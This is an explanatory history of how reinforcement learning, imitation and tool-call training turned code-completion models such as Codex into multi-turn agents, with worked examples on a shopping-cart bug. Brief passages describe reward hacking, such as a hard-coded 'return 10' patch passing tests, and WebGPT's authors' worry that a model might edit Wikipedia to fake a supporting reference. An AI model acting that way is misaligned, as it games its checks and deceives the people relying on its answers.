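# How reinforcement learning on coding and tool-use tasks turned assistants into autonomous agents

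## What is an agent, and how is a language model trained?

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words or symbols are likely to come next. In 2021 programmers were using these models to finish lines of code. By 2026 they were giving them whole jobs, which the models worked on for hours by issuing commands and responding to the results. A model working this way is usually called an agent. Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by scoring its attempts, is one of several methods developers used to get from code completion to agents, and how much it contributed is still unsettled.

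On 29 June 2021, the code-hosting company GitHub announced a preview of Copilot, a code-editor extension for "suggesting whole lines or entire functions" as the programmer typed (GitHub, 2021). According to the preview's web page, the extension sent the programmer's comments and code to a server, where an OpenAI model named Codex wrote the suggestion. If a programmer typed the first line of a function for adding up prices, Copilot might suggest the rest. The programmer was responsible for deciding whether to keep the suggestion and for checking whether it worked.

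By February 2026 OpenAI was using the name Codex for a very different system. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026), an engineer there, described a product whose code was written entirely by the new Codex, about a million lines in five months. From a single prompt it could reproduce a reported bug, write a fix, operate the application to check the fix, submit the change for review, respond to comments and merge the result. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, many while the staff slept. Lopopolo cautioned that this depended heavily on the tooling the team had built around that one repository (the project's store of files). In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story and so partly an advertisement, Silas Alberti of Cognition recalls telling the model Claude Fable 5 at bedtime to keep going until morning, and finding it still making progress eight hours later.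 In November, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) relayed Anthropic's account of an engineer who asked Fable 5.2 for an operating system, which up to 1,000 agents built in about eight days.

Suppose an engineer helped build such models throughout those years. When, if ever, could that engineer have said that agent training had begun?

### Predicting the next token

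Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each a number. A token may be a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. How the text is split matters for code because code contains so much indentation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced the first Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, added tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths to the tokenizer of an older model, GPT-3. That change alone let them represent code with about 30% fewer tokens.

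One small bug can show what each kind of training does. The function below should add up the prices in a shopping cart.

```python
def total(prices):
    t = 0
    for i in range(1, len(prices)):
        t = t + prices[i]
    return t
```

Python numbers list items from 0, so a loop that starts at 1 skips the first price. For the prices 5, 2 and 3, the function returns 5 instead of 10. Using `range(len(prices))` fixes this.

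Now take the text only as far as `range(`. The model's output at that point is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Say, with invented figures, that `len` gets 0.6 and `1` gets 0.1. During training the next token is already there in the file, and the training program computes a loss from it, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the file continues with `len` the loss is 0.51; if it continues with `1` the loss is 2.30. Over a whole document the loss is

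L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The program then shifts the parameters slightly so as to lower the loss, and goes on to more text. A model with no other training than this is a base model.

Training on a file with the correct loop raises the probability of `len`, and training on a file with the bug raises the probability of `1` just as readily, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the program works. Chen and colleagues trained the first Codex this way on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, without any reward. They also had evidence that similarity to a correct solution did not reliably show that a program worked. When they used BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts, to compare the model's programs with reference solutions to 164 hand-written problems,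 wrong programs often scored higher than working ones.

To write code, the model produces one token, the surrounding software appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Without a stopping rule, it would keep writing functions indefinitely. Chen and colleagues therefore set a rule outside the model for when the answer was finished. The sampling program cut off the output when it reached any of a short list of strings, such as the start of a new function or class.

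### Imitation and reward

Developers usually train a base model further. In fine-tuning on examples, they show it prompts with good answers, such as the complaint "order totals come out too low" followed by the corrected loop, and apply the same next-token loss, so the model learns to imitate the answers. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex on correct, self-contained functions, the share of their problems it solved in one attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. Before fine-tuning, some developers add a stage called mid-training, in which they train the model on large amounts of selected data such as code changes or recorded agent sessions.

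Reinforcement learning needs no model answer, only a way of scoring. Suppose that the trainers give the model the complaint and the faulty function, and draw four different patches from it:

- Patch A loops over `range(len(prices))`.
- Patch B loops over `range(0, len(prices) - 1)` and so drops the last price.
- Patch C gets rid of the index and writes `for p in prices`.
- Patch D runs one position past the end of the list and crashes.

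A program tests each patch on the prices 5, 2 and 3. A and C return 10 and get a reward of 1; B and D get 0. The average is 0.5. REINFORCE, an early algorithm of this family, subtracts such an average, or some other baseline b, from each reward r and moves the parameters in the direction

(r − b) ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to answer a after prompt s, and ∇ marks the direction in which a change of the parameters raises its logarithm most steeply. For A and C the bracket is +0.5, so they become more likely. For B and D it is −0.5, and they become less likely.

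If the trainers' example answer is patch A, imitation trains the model towards A's tokens and gives patch C no credit for working, whereas RL rewards A and C equally. If all four patches had failed, every bracket would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing, so this kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. A patch consisting of `return 10` would have earned the full reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended.

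When a program computes the reward, as here, it is called a verifiable reward. The other common source of rewards is a second model, trained on people's judgements to predict which answers they prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Training can also combine imitation and reward. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) had a model try to fix thousands of real bugs, then fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. The tests determined which attempts the model learned from, as a reward would, but the failed attempts were discarded and not used to make similar attempts less likely. Golubev and colleagues count this as a warm-up for RL, not as RL itself.

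### A working definition

As a working definition, an agent is a language model that chooses actions in a loop, sees their effects, and decides when it is done. We test competing definitions in a later section.

It is shorthand to say that a model chooses commands, sees their effects and decides when it is done, since the model only produces tokens. Some of those tokens may form a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that another program reads and carries out. That program, the harness, runs the command inside a sandbox (an isolated container or virtual machine), adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The model chooses in the sense that its output determines which command comes next, and it sees an effect in the sense that the result is now part of the text from which it computes its next output. To let the model decide when it is done, the harness that Golubev and colleagues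 used has a `submit` command, which takes no arguments and ends the attempt, whereas in 2021 a list of strings determined where the attempt ended.

The first version of Copilot meets none of the conditions. A harder case is a script that always fetches the same file, requests a patch from a model, runs the tests and, if they fail, requests another. It has a loop, and the model receives the test results, but a programmer fixed the order of steps in advance, so it is a workflow and the definition excludes it. The last condition can be met partially. Golubev and colleagues also cap the number of turns (a turn is one output of the model and one response from the environment), and Alberti's model had instructions not to stop before morning.

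The definition depends on how people use a model, not on how they trained it. Golubev and colleagues put an off-the-shelf model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, into their harness before training it further. It fixed about 11% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues that scores each fix by running the project's tests. Much of its trouble was with formatting commands correctly. It was a poor agent but still an agent, whether or not its developer, Alibaba, had trained it for that role. Acting as an agent therefore doesn't prove that a model was trained to be one.

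### One step and many steps

In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) draw a mathematical distinction between ordinary RL on language models and what they call agentic RL. They describe both as Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical framework for a decision-maker whose actions change a situation and bring rewards.

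Its terms are these. The state s is everything that is true of the situation at a given moment. An observation o is the part of the state that reaches the decision-maker. An action a is what the decision-maker does. The policy π is the rule that gives each possible action its probability, and here the policy is the language model itself, with its parameters θ. An episode is one attempt, from the prompt to the final reward, and T is the number of steps in it. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode,

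G = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), for t = 0 to T − 1,

where R is the reward for a single step and γ, the discount factor, is a number that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

In ordinary RL, as Zhang and colleagues formalise it, T = 1. There is one prompt, one answer and one reward, and then the episode is over. Agentic RL has T greater than 1, and the process is partially observable, which means that the model gets observations and never the full state. The bug takes this shape in each:

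| | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| State | s₀: the prompt, with the complaint and the text of `cart.py` | sₜ: every file and running process in the sandbox at step t |
| Observation | the whole of s₀ | oₜ: first the complaint, then the output of each command |
| Action | a: one complete patch | aₜ: plain text, or a command that opens a file, edits a line or runs the tests |
| What follows | the end of the episode, with certainty | a new state sₜ₊₁, which depends on sₜ and aₜ |
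| Reward | r(a): 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0 | usually 0 until the end, then 1 or 0; trainers may add partial rewards for progress |
| Training maximises | the average of r(a) | the average of the return G |

The difference matters when other code depends on the bug. Suppose another programmer had noticed that totals were too low and, without looking for the cause, wrote `total(prices) + prices[0]` in a second file, `invoice.py`. Invoices have been correct since then because the two errors cancel out. In the one-step form, the prompt contains only `cart.py`, so the model has no information about this workaround. It produces the obvious patch, invoices now count the first price twice, a test fails and the reward is 0.

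In the many-step form, the observation o₀ is just the complaint. The model first searches for the function (a₀) and gets the name of the file, `cart.py` (o₁). The model opens the file (a₁), gets the text (o₂), corrects the loop (a₂) and receives a confirmation (o₃). Then it runs the project's tests (a₃), and o₄ shows a failure in `invoice.py`, where the test expected 10 and got 15. The model removes the extra term (a₄), runs the tests again (a₅), gets a clean result and submits (a₆). The final check passes and the reward is 1. With γ at 0.99, the return is 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, so a shorter route to the same repair would have had a slightly higher return. The full record of actions and observations is called a trajectory.

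At step 4, the model needs a record of steps 0 to 3. Zhang and colleagues write the choice of action as depending on the current observation. Golubev and colleagues make it depend on the whole history, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), which is closer to practice because the harness keeps adding to one long text. Zhang and colleagues stress that an agent's environment changes unpredictably, but Golubev and colleagues tried to prevent this in their software tasks by running the tests 50 times and discarding tasks with inconsistent results. The sandbox in the example would be perfectly predictable to anyone who had read every file, so the model's uncertainty comes from the files it has not read.

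Zhang and colleagues call one-step RL "preference-based" fine-tuning in their survey. The label can be confusing because the category includes training in which a rule-based program checks the answer and nobody's preferences are involved. The source of the reward is separate from the number of steps. Trainers can run real tests on a real repository and still be doing one-step RL if the model submits its whole patch at once. Golubev and colleagues describe SWE-RL, another training method from 2025, in those terms.

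### When every token counts as an action

The line between T = 1 and T greater than 1 is less firm than it looks. A model writes its answer token by token, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the parts:

π(a | h) = Π π(aₖ | h, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁),

where aₖ is now the k-th token of the answer. Nothing prevents anyone from calling each token an action and the text so far a state. A patch of twelve tokens is then an episode with T = 12, and a model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning before its patch has gone through more than ten thousand steps. On this description there has never been any one-step RL on language models to speak of, and an engineer who counted steps could have dated agent training to the first reward anybody gave a model for a sentence.

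Golubev and colleagues accept the description but call it a degenerate case, because the environment provides no feedback. After each token, the new state is the old text plus that token, so everything in it comes from either the original prompt or the model. In the trajectory above, the line "expected 10, got 15" came from outside both. A model reasoning at length might guess at such a failure, correct itself and change its plan, but its reasoning can't contain the result of a test that nobody has run.

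T in the survey's formula therefore has to count turns in which something responds to the model. Neither the length of the output nor the number of exchanges in everyday use is a guide to T. A chat assistant may hold a conversation of fifty turns with a person who responds to every one. But if its trainers scored single replies and ended the episode after each, as in the ordinary RL that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model had no environment that responded to it during training.

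## Was there agent training behind code completion and chat?

The models most people used in 2021 and 2022 had no agent training, if that means RL over many turns. Codex was trained without any reward, and ChatGPT's trainers scored one reply at a time. But in December 2021, a group at OpenAI reported using RL to train a language model that searched the web and followed links, although the group did not use RL in the models it presented as its best.

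### Codex and HumanEval

The first Codex was a GPT model with up to 12 billion parameters, which Chen and colleagues trained further on 100 billion tokens of code. They started from GPT-3 because programmers would describe what they wanted in English, which GPT-3 already handled well. This made training faster but, to their surprise, did not improve the finished model. The model took no actions during this training, since the next token always came from a file somebody had already written.

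Chen and colleagues wrote 164 problems to test the model and named the benchmark HumanEval. Each prompt contains the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs it against an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. The problems had to be new because GitHub, and therefore the training data, already contained solutions to many published ones. The tests ran in a sandbox with almost no network access because code from a model might do damage.

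The score is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues drew n attempts per problem (they used 200), counted the c attempts that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. Take the four patches for the shopping cart, of which A and C worked, so that n = 4 and c = 2. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. For k = 2 there are six possible pairs, and only the pair of B and D contains no working patch, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, about 0.83. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 0.75, because it allows for picking the same bad patch twice. Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased.

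GPT-3 solved none of the problems. GPT-J, an open model whose training text was about 8% GitHub code, did better, and Codex did much better:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

(Chen and colleagues give the last figure as 70.2% in their abstract.) A Codex model one-twentieth the size of GPT-J outperformed it, so the gain came largely from the choice of training text.

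Chen and colleagues describe generating many attempts as an approximation to the way programmers try things and fix bugs. The approximation is loose because every attempt starts from the same prompt, with no information about earlier failures. Someone also has to pick the good attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, the version of Codex fine-tuned on correct functions solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests were used to choose, but 44.5% when the choice was the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. A programmer waiting for a suggestion in an editor usually has no tests for the function yet.

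Chen and colleagues came close to RL when they made that fine-tuned version in 2021. They had the tasks, a sandbox and an automatic check, but they never used a pass or fail as a reward. They collected 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview sites and about 40,000 from open-source projects, all with unit tests. Codex then made 100 attempts at each problem, about five million in all, and a program ran them. Chen and colleagues used the results only to filter the problems, dropping any that no attempt solved as ambiguous or too hard. They then trained the model to imitate the reference solutions to the rest.

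*Historical Foundations*, a University of Virginia lecture outline on coding agents, lists Copilot as the first coding agent in widespread commercial use. That label was given in hindsight, since the Copilot of 2021 meets none of the conditions in the working definition. Codex was also poorly suited to long jobs. When Chen and colleagues chained simple text operations in a description, such as converting a string to lower case and then removing every third character, each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three.

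HumanEval did not stay difficult for long. By late 2023, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) listed a score of 94.4% for LATS, a program that wraps GPT-4 in a search over possible answers, beside OpenAI's figure of 67% for GPT-4 alone. The survey also lists 82% for GPT-4, because different works report different scores. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the program around the model.

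### A reward for one answer

Chen and colleagues also found a problem that training on more code would not fix. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also asked for correct code, and the gap was wider for larger models. Next-token training should produce this behavior, since buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code. GPT-3 had the same problem with ordinary requests, because a plausible continuation of a question on the internet isn't always a helpful answer.

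Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RL from human feedback at OpenAI to train models they called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate answers the labellers had written for about 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine replies from the models, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

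From these pairs they trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a reply y. Its loss on one pair is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where y₁ is the reply that the labeller preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred reply scores one point higher, the reward model in effect predicts the labeller's choice with probability 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

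Then came the RL. For about 31,000 further prompts the model wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a more elaborate relative of REINFORCE, adjusted the parameters. The quantity to maximise was the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the imitation-trained model it started from, and β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting from π₀. Papers call this a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In an invented example, β is 0.1 and a gushing reply scores 3.0. If training has made that reply a thousand times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 6.9, so the penalty is 0.69 and the final score is 2.31. A plainer reply that scores 2.5 and is no likelier than before has no penalty,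 so its final score is higher.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the labellers' preferences. It predicted them correctly about 72% of the time, roughly as often as the labellers agreed with one another. Without some restraint, training could push the model towards odd replies that score well but that nobody likes, which would be reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues found that RL also made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. In their main version, they added next-token training on ordinary text to the objective, which greatly reduced these declines.

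Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. RL accounts for only part of this improvement, because the imitation stage had already lifted the model well above GPT-3.

None of this trained models to act over many turns. Ouyang and colleagues call their setting a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, where each pull of the lever either pays out or doesn't and the game then starts over. It is the one-step form of RL, with a customer's request as the prompt. The training also included little code. InstructGPT could answer questions about code, but Ouyang and colleagues noted that such requests were very rare in the fine-tuning data and counted this ability as generalisation.

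ChatGPT's users hold long conversations with it, but OpenAI still trained its reward model on rankings of single replies. At launch, OpenAI (2022) said the method was the same as InstructGPT's, with small differences in how it collected data. For the imitation stage, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. For the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, drew several alternatives to it and had trainers rank them. The prompt included the conversation before that message. Trainers did not see how the user would respond to each alternative, so a reply that saved three later exchanges could earn extra credit only if a trainer foresaw the saving.

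OpenAI also said that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense because "there's currently no source of truth" during RL training. The reward came from a model of what people liked. A test suite provides a limited source of truth, but rewards computed by running code came later.

### The code model underneath

It would be natural to suppose that chat assistants came first and then learned to program. In OpenAI's case the order was closer to the reverse. Answering a question from Machida (2023), in *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, a moderator at Microsoft quoted the index of models that OpenAI kept for researchers. It listed three models in what OpenAI called the GPT-3.5 series:

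- code-davinci-002, a base model "good for pure code-completion tasks"
- text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model built on code-davinci-002
- text-davinci-003, an improvement on text-davinci-002

OpenAI had trained the series on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Chen and colleagues gathered the data for the first Codex in May 2020, so code-davinci-002 was a later model. In the launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote only that it had fine-tuned the chatbot from a model in this series. If the index was complete, that model was either code-davinci-002 or derived from it, so ChatGPT began as a model for completing code and text that OpenAI then trained to hold a conversation.

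Even people who followed the subject closely found it hard to tell how much RL went into that teaching. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), which quoted the data company Scale, text-davinci-003 used RL from human feedback. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had learned by imitating human demonstrations and the models' own highly rated answers. OpenAI called both models InstructGPT, so for much of 2022 many outsiders believed that text-davinci-002 had been trained with RL. In the forum thread *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, whose title is disputed in the thread, one participant admits making this mistake and challenges the others to find anyone who hadn't. Outsiders could not settle the question by using the model, because imitating highly rated answers and RL both push a model towards answers that people rate highly.

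The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, as writing in November 2022 that text-davinci-003 scored higher on human preference than its base model "without being fundamentally more capable". He also wrote that aligning it had taken very little compute and data compared with pretraining. This is one insider's summary, but it fits the experiments of Ouyang and colleagues, in which RL made the model more useful to people but, without the added term, worse at some standard tests. This evidence suggests that most of ChatGPT's coding ability at launch came from training to predict the next token.

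### A browsing agent in 2021

OpenAI wanted agents that could use computers before it had capable language models. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a platform on which a program would look at the pixels of a screen and operate a virtual keyboard and mouse, "like a human does". The first release had a thousand environments. Most were games, but 80 were small browser tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email client. OpenAI had also begun work on a task in which the agent searched for a flight on a recorded copy of a real website. Clark (2016) announced the launch on behalf of OpenAI in *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI*, and suggested that environments and computing power, more than fixed datasets, were now the "strategic battleground" of AI.

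Universe agents mostly began with no knowledge. OpenAI said researchers let such agents "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials until some action earned a reward. That can work in a racing game, but RL got stuck on some of the browser tasks because random clicking almost never earned a reward. Imitating recorded human sessions solved those tasks, and OpenAI recommended starting with imitation and then using RL.

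Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, followed the same order five years later, but they started from GPT-3, which could already process written language. They built a text-only browser. At each step, the model received a written summary that included the question and the visible part of the current page, and had to choose one command from a short list. It could search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, go back, or quote a passage to keep as a reference. When it issued a stop command or reached a limit, it received the question and its saved quotations and wrote an answer with references. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model's only record of earlier pages was the summary.

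WebGPT was an agent by the working definition. It chose actions in a loop, the pages it received depended on those actions, and it could end the search itself, though the final evaluations capped it at 100 actions.

Nakano and colleagues used four methods, and only one of them was RL:

1. **Imitation.** People answered questions in the same browser, mostly questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model learned to reproduce their commands from about 6,000 such demonstrations. Without this step GPT-3 had no way of knowing which commands were valid.
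2. **A reward model.** People compared pairs of answers, about 21,500 pairs in all, and a second model learned to predict their choices.
3. **RL.** Starting from the imitation model, PPO trained the model on whole episodes of browsing and answering. The reward model's score arrived at the end, with a penalty for drift like the one in InstructGPT.
4. **Selection.** The model answered the same question 4, 16 or 64 times, and the reward model picked the best answer. This changed no parameters.

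The RL stage was an early case of agentic RL. Its full episodes were multi-turn in the sense used in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, with a single reward at the end for up to 100 browsing actions. But after each full episode, Nakano and colleagues inserted 15 single-step episodes in which the model skipped the browsing and wrote a new answer from the same references. They had found that answering explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did, in far fewer steps. The change roughly halved the number of samples they needed.

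People preferred the largest RL model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 68% for selection from 64 attempts without RL. Combining the two was hardly better than selection alone, and Nakano and colleagues left RL out of their main models "for simplicity". The model that beat the human demonstrators in 56% of comparisons, and the top-voted Reddit answers in 69%, used imitation and selection.

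The comparison was only partly fair to RL. Selecting from 64 attempts takes 64 times as much computing power per question as the RL model's single attempt, and Nakano and colleagues found RL useful when little computing power was available for answering. Selection also had the benefit of hindsight, since the model could visit many more websites before an answer was chosen. Most of the reward model's training data came from models trained without RL, which may have made the reward model easier for RL to exploit. However, much of RL's apparent early lead over imitation disappeared once Nakano and colleagues tuned the imitation model more carefully.

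Selection remained attractive for browsing. *BrowserAgent* (2025) generated many attempts with its model, kept the best and fine-tuned the model on them, which moved selection from the time of use into training.

Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. RL would probably reinforce this tactic if the model discovered it, even if no human demonstrator had ever used it. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only send searches and follow existing links, and was far from capable of getting around those limits. For more capable models, they wanted a higher burden of proof before anyone allowed access to the web, "even at train time". In a bandit environment, the model can only return a reply, so there is no comparable concern about what it might do to the world during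 training.

WebGPT came out three months before the InstructGPT paper and almost a year before ChatGPT, so the dates don't fit a steady progression from completion to chat to agents. Five people, including John Schulman and Long Ouyang, co-wrote both the WebGPT and InstructGPT papers. The same researchers were therefore working on multi-turn and single-reply RL at nearly the same time, and the single-reply kind went into ChatGPT. Alex Ray had worked on agents even earlier. OpenAI's credits for Universe, a 2016 set of environments for computer-using agents, list Ray under core infrastructure. Ray later co-wrote the Codex and InstructGPT papers, which covered models that completed functions and answered single prompts.

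## How did models learn to call tools?

Models learned to call tools mostly by imitation. Between late 2022 and the end of 2024, researchers taught them using examples in the prompt, calls inserted into training text, and recordings of other models at work. None of these methods needed reinforcement learning. WebGPT had already operated a browser in 2021, but its commands were specific to that browser. The newer methods could work with any tool that accepts and returns text.

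### One tool call

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant about the weather in Boston, an example from Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Announces API Updates*. The model's parameters can't contain today's weather, so the developer puts a description of a tool into the prompt ahead of the question. In simplified form:

```json
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather for a place",
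  "parameters": {"location": "string", "unit": "celsius or fahrenheit"}
}
```

The model then writes a call:

```json
{"name": "get_current_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Boston", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

Nothing happens outside the model until the harness acts on the call. The harness recognises the format, reads the tool's name and arguments, and sends a request to a weather service. It adds the reply, say "14 degrees, rain", to the text, labels it as a tool result and runs the model again. The next output may be an answer to the user or another call. If the model leaves out a quotation mark, the harness can't read the call and may return an error message. The harness can also refuse the call or ask the user for permission first.

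To use tools well, a model has to call one when it needs it and not otherwise, format the call exactly right, and base its answer on what the tool returns.

### Learning from the prompt

The easiest way to teach a model to call tools is to show it examples. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) put between one and six worked examples in the prompt of Google's PaLM-540B, without changing the model's parameters. Each example was a person's record of solving a similar task, with thoughts, actions and observations in turn. For general-knowledge questions, the model could take three actions. `search` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, `lookup` returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and `finish` ended the attempt with an answer. A thought was free text, such as a note that the paragraph did not give the date and that another search was needed. Thoughts had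 no effect on the environment and served only as context for later steps.

By the working definition, PaLM with a ReAct prompt was an agent, though nobody had changed its parameters to make it one. It also did better than some systems trained for the same tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of the games, compared with 37% for a system trained to imitate 100,000 expert sessions for each type of chore. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, 40% of ReAct's purchases met every requirement, compared with 28.7% for a model trained by imitation and RL and 59.6% for human experts. Pretraining was partly responsible, since PaLM had 540 billion parameters and had already learned household facts such as where people keep desk lamps.

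ReAct was less impressive on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. It answered 27.4% correctly, slightly fewer than PaLM did when it reasoned without any tool. Yao and colleagues attributed 47% of a sample of ReAct's failures to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's performance in tasks such as ALFWorld depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, rather than on alternating thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. Yao and colleagues had written separate examples for each type of chore, so the resemblance was close. If this criticism is right, the model was largely copying the sessions in its prompt.

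Yao and colleagues also trained models on such agent sessions, without RL, as a side experiment in their 2022 paper on prompting. They collected 3,000 sessions in which the prompted model had reached the correct answer and fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on them. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did better than the 62-billion-parameter model did with any of the prompts.

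### Learning from annotated text

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model produce its own training data. They started with ordinary web text and GPT-J, the open model that had trailed Codex on HumanEval. Given a few examples, GPT-J inserted calls into the text, to a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search or a question-answering model. A program ran the calls and kept those that satisfied

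L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

L⁺ is the loss on the words that follow when the model is given both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the loss with no call and the loss with the call but no result. A call stays in the text only if L⁺ is lower than L⁻ by at least the threshold τ. In one example from Schick and colleagues, 400 of 1,400 participants pass a test, and the text then gives the percentage. The call `Calculator(400 / 1400)` returns 0.29. If this raised the probability of the token "29" from 0.05 to 0.8 (invented figures), the loss on that token would fall from 3.00 to 0.22, and with τ at 1 the call would stay. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls included.

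The filter keeps calls that make text easier to predict, but those calls aren't always useful. A search for "Fast train success" returned an article about a pop single, unrelated to the text, and still lowered the loss by 0.92. The method nevertheless improved results on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the model solved 40.4% with tools and 14.8% with calls disabled. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, solved 14.0%.

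Toolformer called tools often partly because of the program that ran it. Schick and colleagues had that program start a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens, even if it wasn't the most likely. On one set of questions, the model called a tool every time with this rule, but only 8.5% of the time without it. They also allowed only one call per input so that the model couldn't keep calling tools forever. They had generated each call separately, so the training text had no examples of one call using another's result. For this reason, Toolformer was not an agent, even though it was trained to use tools.

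OpenAI brought tool calls to its commercial models in June 2023 under the name function calling. Willison explained the same day, in *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*, that developers could send GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 descriptions of their functions, and the model would return the name and arguments of one it wanted to call. The developer's own code ran the function and passed the result back. Willison called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern", but Weights & Biases reported that OpenAI had also fine-tuned the models to recognise when a request needed a function. This training let a description of the tool replace ReAct's sample sessions. "Fine-tuned" can refer to imitation or to RL, so the word alone doesn't show which OpenAI used.

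### Which tokens count

Anyone who trains on recorded tool use has to decide which tokens the model should learn to produce. A record of the Boston exchange contains the question, the call, the weather service's reply and the final answer. Plain next-token training would count them all. The usual practice is to multiply each token's loss by a number called a mask:

L(θ) = −Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

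where mᵢ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for tokens from the user or a tool. The reply stays in the context, so the model learns to use it without learning to write it.

If the model gave "14" a probability of 0.05, this token would add 3.0 to the loss without the mask. Training would then make the model more likely to write that it is 14 degrees in Boston, which was correct only on one afternoon. A model that has learned to write tool replies may also invent one after its call, if the harness doesn't stop it in time, and give the user an answer based on a made-up temperature. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook by Verma (2026), has a whole chapter on a masking bug that "silently kills" this kind of fine-tuning. Some developers use weights other than zero and one. *AgentTune* (2026) gives tool calls a weight of 2, on the grounds that a malformed call does more harm than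 imprecise prose.

The early experiments did not limit the training loss to the model's own output. Schick and colleagues used the ordinary loss on their annotated text and had the program interrupt the model where a result should appear. Yao and colleagues trained their smaller models on the observations as well as the actions. By October 2023, Zeng, Liu and colleagues were computing the loss only on the model's own output in *AgentTuning* (2023).

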